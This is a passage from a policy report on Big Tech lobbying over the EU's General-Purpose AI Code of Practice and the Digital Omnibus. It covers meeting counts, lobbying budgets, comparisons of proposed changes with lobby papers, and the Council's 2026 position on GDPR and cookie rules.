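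The groups had some reason to expect a result, because the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. During the inquiry in another case, described by the European Ombudsman (2023), the Commission ended a competition consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might see the outcome as biased.

No outcome of the 2025 complaint had been published as of late 2026, and it is unclear whether the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The overview of key cases in the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* includes one on technical standards for AI but none on the contractors. The standards case closed on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case details published with a reply from the European Commission (2026).

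### The final Code and its signatories

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Under its safety chapter, providers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this mandatory list. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether a model poses any. This is arguably a little stricter than the third draft, but well short of what the critics wanted.

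The experts dropped the measure on other people's datasets, to the companies' benefit, but strengthened the one on infringing output. Signatories must use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent such output and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. The third draft, published in March, had set a standard of reasonable efforts, according to the Observatory.

The trade association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". But Virkkunen said, in a statement carried in the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs."

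A later dispute raised the question of who is responsible for the Code's text. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the Code seemed to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from the Act's duty to keep information on energy consumption. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman closed the resulting inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

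A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By early August, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the six companies that had met Stengg, were on the Commission's list of signatories. Anthropic and Mistral AI had also signed, while xAI had accepted only the safety chapter.

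Meta refused to sign the Code. Its top lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The other companies may have signed without getting the text they wanted, because the Act's duties applied from 2 August whether they signed or not. The Commission also offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden", as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

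## Lobbying over the AI Act's timetable and the Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

The Code of Practice could only explain how to comply with the AI Act. Changing the Act's duties or dates required new legislation, and the Digital Omnibus gave companies a chance to seek those changes. Three weeks before the Commission presented the Omnibus, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a count of Big Tech's meetings with EU policymakers in the first half of 2025.

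### The October 2025 count

Big Tech companies held 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from January to June 2025, according to the groups' count, reported by Marinescu (2025) in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. AI came up in 58 of the Commission meetings (40%), and data centres and cloud services, the next most common topic, in 23.

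MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) quotes the groups as saying that Big Tech held "an average of three lobbying meetings a day". That figure combines meetings with the Commission and meetings with MEPs, and the latter account for almost two of the three. The groups' average of 1.17 Commission meetings per working day implies a period of about 125 working days, and 378 meetings over that period is about three a day.

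The count covers the whole Commission, and the reported figures do not separate out Virkkunen's cabinet.

Amazon had 43 Commission meetings, Microsoft 36, Google 35, Apple 29 and Meta 27. These add up to 170, which is 24 more than the total of 146, probably because some meetings were joint, although the press reports do not say so. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* says that Apple's lobbyists "took part in" 29 of the 146, which fits this explanation. For example, Virkkunen's adviser Werner Stengg met six companies about the Code in May, four of them Big Tech. That meeting would count once in the total but four times in the company figures.

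The groups also reported that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget had reached a record €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, and Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* puts Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. But the number of registered digital organisations rose from 565 to 733, so the average budget barely changed, from about €200,000 to €206,000. Marinescu attributes the new registrations partly to the arrival of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and partly to the stricter transparency rules. Some of the increase in the total therefore reflects better disclosure, but some is real growth among the largest spenders, since Amazon alone added more than €4 million.

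The groups' 2026 report used a narrower sample, in which large technology companies spent €73 million, more than any other sector (Pisonero Hernández, *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*). Meta still spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Amazon at €9 million and Apple at €8 million.

### The reality checks of September 2025

DG CONNECT held five reality checks in September 2025 to prepare the Omnibus. On 16 October, Bram Vranken, a researcher at the Observatory, filed an access request for the lists of people invited or attending and the organisations they represented.

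DG CONNECT had until 6 November to answer. On that day it extended the deadline to 27 November because it had to consult other services. The new deadline was eight days after the planned presentation of the Omnibus. Vranken objected that EU law allows an extension only in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document, and that this request concerned only the participants' affiliations. DG CONNECT later sent a reply with four attachments. In November the Observatory published an article criticising the Commission's meetings with industry before the Omnibus as secretive.

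The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* calls reality checks "an opaque, confidential space" and says the Commission's standard transparency rules do not apply to them. Any published entries for them would normally be in DG CONNECT's list, not Virkkunen's. The Good Lobby reports that business made up 71.1% of participants and civil society 11.3% in a separate format, the Commissioners' twice-yearly implementation dialogues. The reality checks may have had a different balance.

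The secrecy may continue. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's law-making, and the Commission began to revise its procedures in response. The revision sets no requirements on transparency, balance or registration for reality checks, according to *By invitation only*, a study by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) of an earlier omnibus that covered companies' sustainability duties.

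### Eight changes set beside lobby papers

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their main analysis of the package, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). It compares eight changes proposed by the Commission with lobby papers on the same subjects. Five of the changes concerned privacy law, mostly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and three concerned the AI Act. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight aligned closely with technology companies' positions.

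The table compares the proposed changes with the groups' quoted demands. The last column is this report's interpretation of the quoted wording, not the groups' own rating.

| Proposed change | Demand the groups quoted | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data without names stops being personal for a company that cannot identify the people | DigitalEurope wanted nearly the same rule | Close |
| Companies may refuse people who "abuse" the right to see their data | Google wanted to refuse when an answer takes "disproportionate effort" | Partial |
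| "Legitimate interest" covers AI training on personal data | CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted this confirmed | Close |
| Companies may automate more decisions about people | Insurance Europe wanted this, with safeguards | Close, but with insurers |
| Part of the cookie rule moves into the GDPR, with new exceptions | Google and Microsoft suggested both steps | Close |
| Providers no longer register AI systems that they judge not to be high-risk | Dot Europe wanted exactly this | Close |
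| High-risk duties start later | CCIA, DigitalEurope and Meta wanted a delay | Close in aim |
| More AI systems may use sensitive data to correct bias | Google and the trade association ITI wanted this | Close |

Insurers were the exception. The GDPR restricts decisions made by computer alone, such as refusing a loan, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to credit scores. Insurance Europe wanted the restriction to become "a right of the data subject and not an ex-ante prohibition". CCIA had complained only about overlapping definitions. The groups concluded that insurers' lobbying was probably decisive, although their evidence is again that the texts are similar.

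The match on access to personal data is weaker than the count of seven suggests. Google and the Commission wanted to amend the same sentence of the GDPR, but Google wanted to base refusals of access requests on the cost of answering them, while the Commission wanted to base them on the requester's motive. The German government had also lobbied for the change.

The AI Act classes certain systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and lending. Their providers must manage risks and meet standards of accuracy and transparency. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. CCIA asked the Commission to delay the Act "until at least 12 months after" guidance, codes or technical standards became available. DigitalEurope wanted the same interval after standards were published, but only for the high-risk duties. Meta asked the Commission to "first pause the implementation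 and enforcement" of the Act.

The Commission's proposal adopted the link to standards. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring would start six months after the Commission had decided that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the duties would start twelve months after that decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. The industry thus got the link it wanted, but only half the interval it wanted for systems in areas such as hiring. As late as the end of October, Kroet had reported that the Commission was not considering a "stop the clock" on the Act.

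A provider whose AI system falls into a high-risk area can avoid the duties for high-risk systems by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk. The AI Act required the provider to register such a system in a public database, and the Commission proposed to delete that requirement. DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems", while Dot Europe, whose members include Big Tech companies, had asked for an exemption only for systems that providers had decided posed no significant risk.

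The groups say the deletion would remove "any possibility of public oversight". That claim is overstated, because providers would still have to document their assessments and show them to national authorities on request. But journalists and campaigners would lose the list of systems to ask about, and authorities would find it harder to know which assessments to request.

### From similar texts to influence

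Much of this similarity could arise without influence, because technology companies ask for so many things that a search for matches will usually find some. As in their work on the Code, the groups did not count the demands that failed, although the same lobby papers contain several. Meta wanted the whole AI Act paused and DigitalEurope wanted the database abolished, but the Commission did neither. According to Marinescu, Apple had called for the repeal of the Digital Markets Act, which the Omnibus did not propose either.

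Many of the quoted papers were responses to the Commission's call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal followed five weeks later, so officials had probably settled much of its content by the time the call closed. The companies may have made the same requests earlier, but the submissions alone don't prove it.

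Late technical standards were another reason to act, because they made the August 2026 date difficult for European companies as well. Renate Nikolay, a senior DG CONNECT official, told MEPs in January 2026 that the simplification agenda "has nothing to do with US lobbying", Euronews reported. She attributed it to reports on the EU's economy by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a feeling among European businesses that Europe regulated too heavily. Her answer explains why the Commission wanted to simplify digital law, but not why it chose particular clauses.

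Lobbying influence is most plausible for the narrowest changes. A general wish for less red tape does not lead directly to the deletion of one paragraph about self-exempted AI systems, and Dot Europe had asked for that specific relief. But officials looking for paperwork to cut could have found the paragraph themselves. Drafts or internal emails showing who first suggested the deletion would be stronger evidence than another lobbying text that matches it.

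The analysis uses data on meetings with MEPs, not Virkkunen's meeting record. Meta met far-right MEPs 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, up from once in the previous term. It met four of them in the week of 8 December 2025, and most of the entries for those meetings mentioned the Omnibus. The December meetings came after the Commission's proposal, so they may affect Parliament's amendments but cannot explain what the Commission wrote.

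The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* collected replies to this analysis and to another, by the Observatory, about social media. Apple, TikTok and DigitalEurope were among those that rejected the claims. In its reply of 23 February, DigitalEurope (2026) welcomed the chance "to clarify its positions". Google, Meta and Dot Europe did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment.

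The Good Lobby wrote that someone fills the gap "when public consultations and impact assessments are skipped". The claim about consultations is wrong for the Digital Omnibus. Commission slides on the Council of the EU's website list three public consultations, the call for evidence, implementation dialogues, reality checks and a panel of small companies.

The Commission provided supporting analysis for the Digital Omnibus but proposed it without a comprehensive impact assessment, as Turki (2026) noted in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. Such an assessment would have compared alternatives and estimated their effects on people as well as companies. Without one, outsiders have less information about why the Commission preferred one option to another.

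### The AI amendments become law

Parliament and the member states had to agree quickly on the AI proposal because, as Osborne Clarke warned in February in *Digital Omnibus package* (2026), the first high-risk duties would otherwise apply from 2 August. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

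The law postpones the high-risk duties to two fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which were the latest possible under the Commission's proposal. This gives companies certainty, because an early Commission decision on standards can no longer bring the duties forward. But CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a guarantee of twelve months to apply the standards, which the law does not provide. If the standards appear in mid-2027, providers facing the December 2027 date will have about six months to apply them.

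In July 2026, industry complained that the wider simplification drive was too slow, while digital rights groups complained that it went too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

### The data proposal in the Council

The other half of the package, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, has moved more slowly and is not yet law. Most of the lobbying over it in 2026 took place in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

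In early 2026, under Cyprus's presidency, the Council's first draft compromise deleted the Commission's new definition of personal data. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described this as the end of the Commission's reform. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the draft had also dropped the proposed looser rules on automated decisions.

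Meta also followed the negotiations closely. In March its chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, Martin Ruby, emailed a Danish official to say he had heard that the Council was about to withdraw some of the Commission's proposals, and asked for time to discuss it. The email appears in the groups' latest analysis, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), published on 28 October.

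Ireland took over the presidency in July. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported that a draft of 3 September reinstated the provision on legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data for AI without asking for consent. On 21 October the governments announced a common position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It differs from the Commission's proposal on several points:

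- **Personal data:** The Council keeps the GDPR's definition but adds rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that the EU's data protection authorities had opposed the Commission's definition.
- **AI training:** The Council accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that AI providers often rely on it already, although its use was legally disputed. The Council also allows some use of sensitive data, with more safeguards than the Commission had proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).
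- **Cookies:** The Council leaves the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive and widens the exceptions to consent. It rejects the Commission's plan to let people set their tracking choice once, for example in their browser, which civil society groups had liked.

The Council's position on cookies resembles Google's second choice. Google had asked the Commission to move the cookie rule into the GDPR or, failing that, to add exceptions for audience measurement, limits on how often a person sees an advert, and fraud prevention. The Council's text exempts audience measurement, device security, and cookies that cap the number of adverts (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Publishers and telecoms companies had also lobbied against strict cookie rules for years.

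Duffy attributes the Council's turn to a massive Big Tech campaign with help from Germany and Ireland. The article says many of Big Tech's main lobbying messages appear in the Irish text. It adds that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at an award ceremony in September 2025 and promised that AI would get the training data it needs.

The Irish Times' *Details of Taoiseach’s correspondence with tech giant Apple withheld on security grounds* (2026) provides independent evidence of access in Ireland, reporting that large technology companies lobbied the government on AI and online safety before the presidency began. Google hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the presidency while protesters gathered across the street, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026).

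Germany voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Government sources told Rudl that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. Germany also wanted to let websites repeat a cookie request after three months instead of four. It may still have supported the AI provisions, as Duffy says, since a government can back parts of a text it votes against. But the vote makes it harder to present the final position as Germany's achievement.

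Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations on a final text begin. By October, MEPs had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group that opposes much of the package. On 17 November, Turki reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and the proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse such requests.
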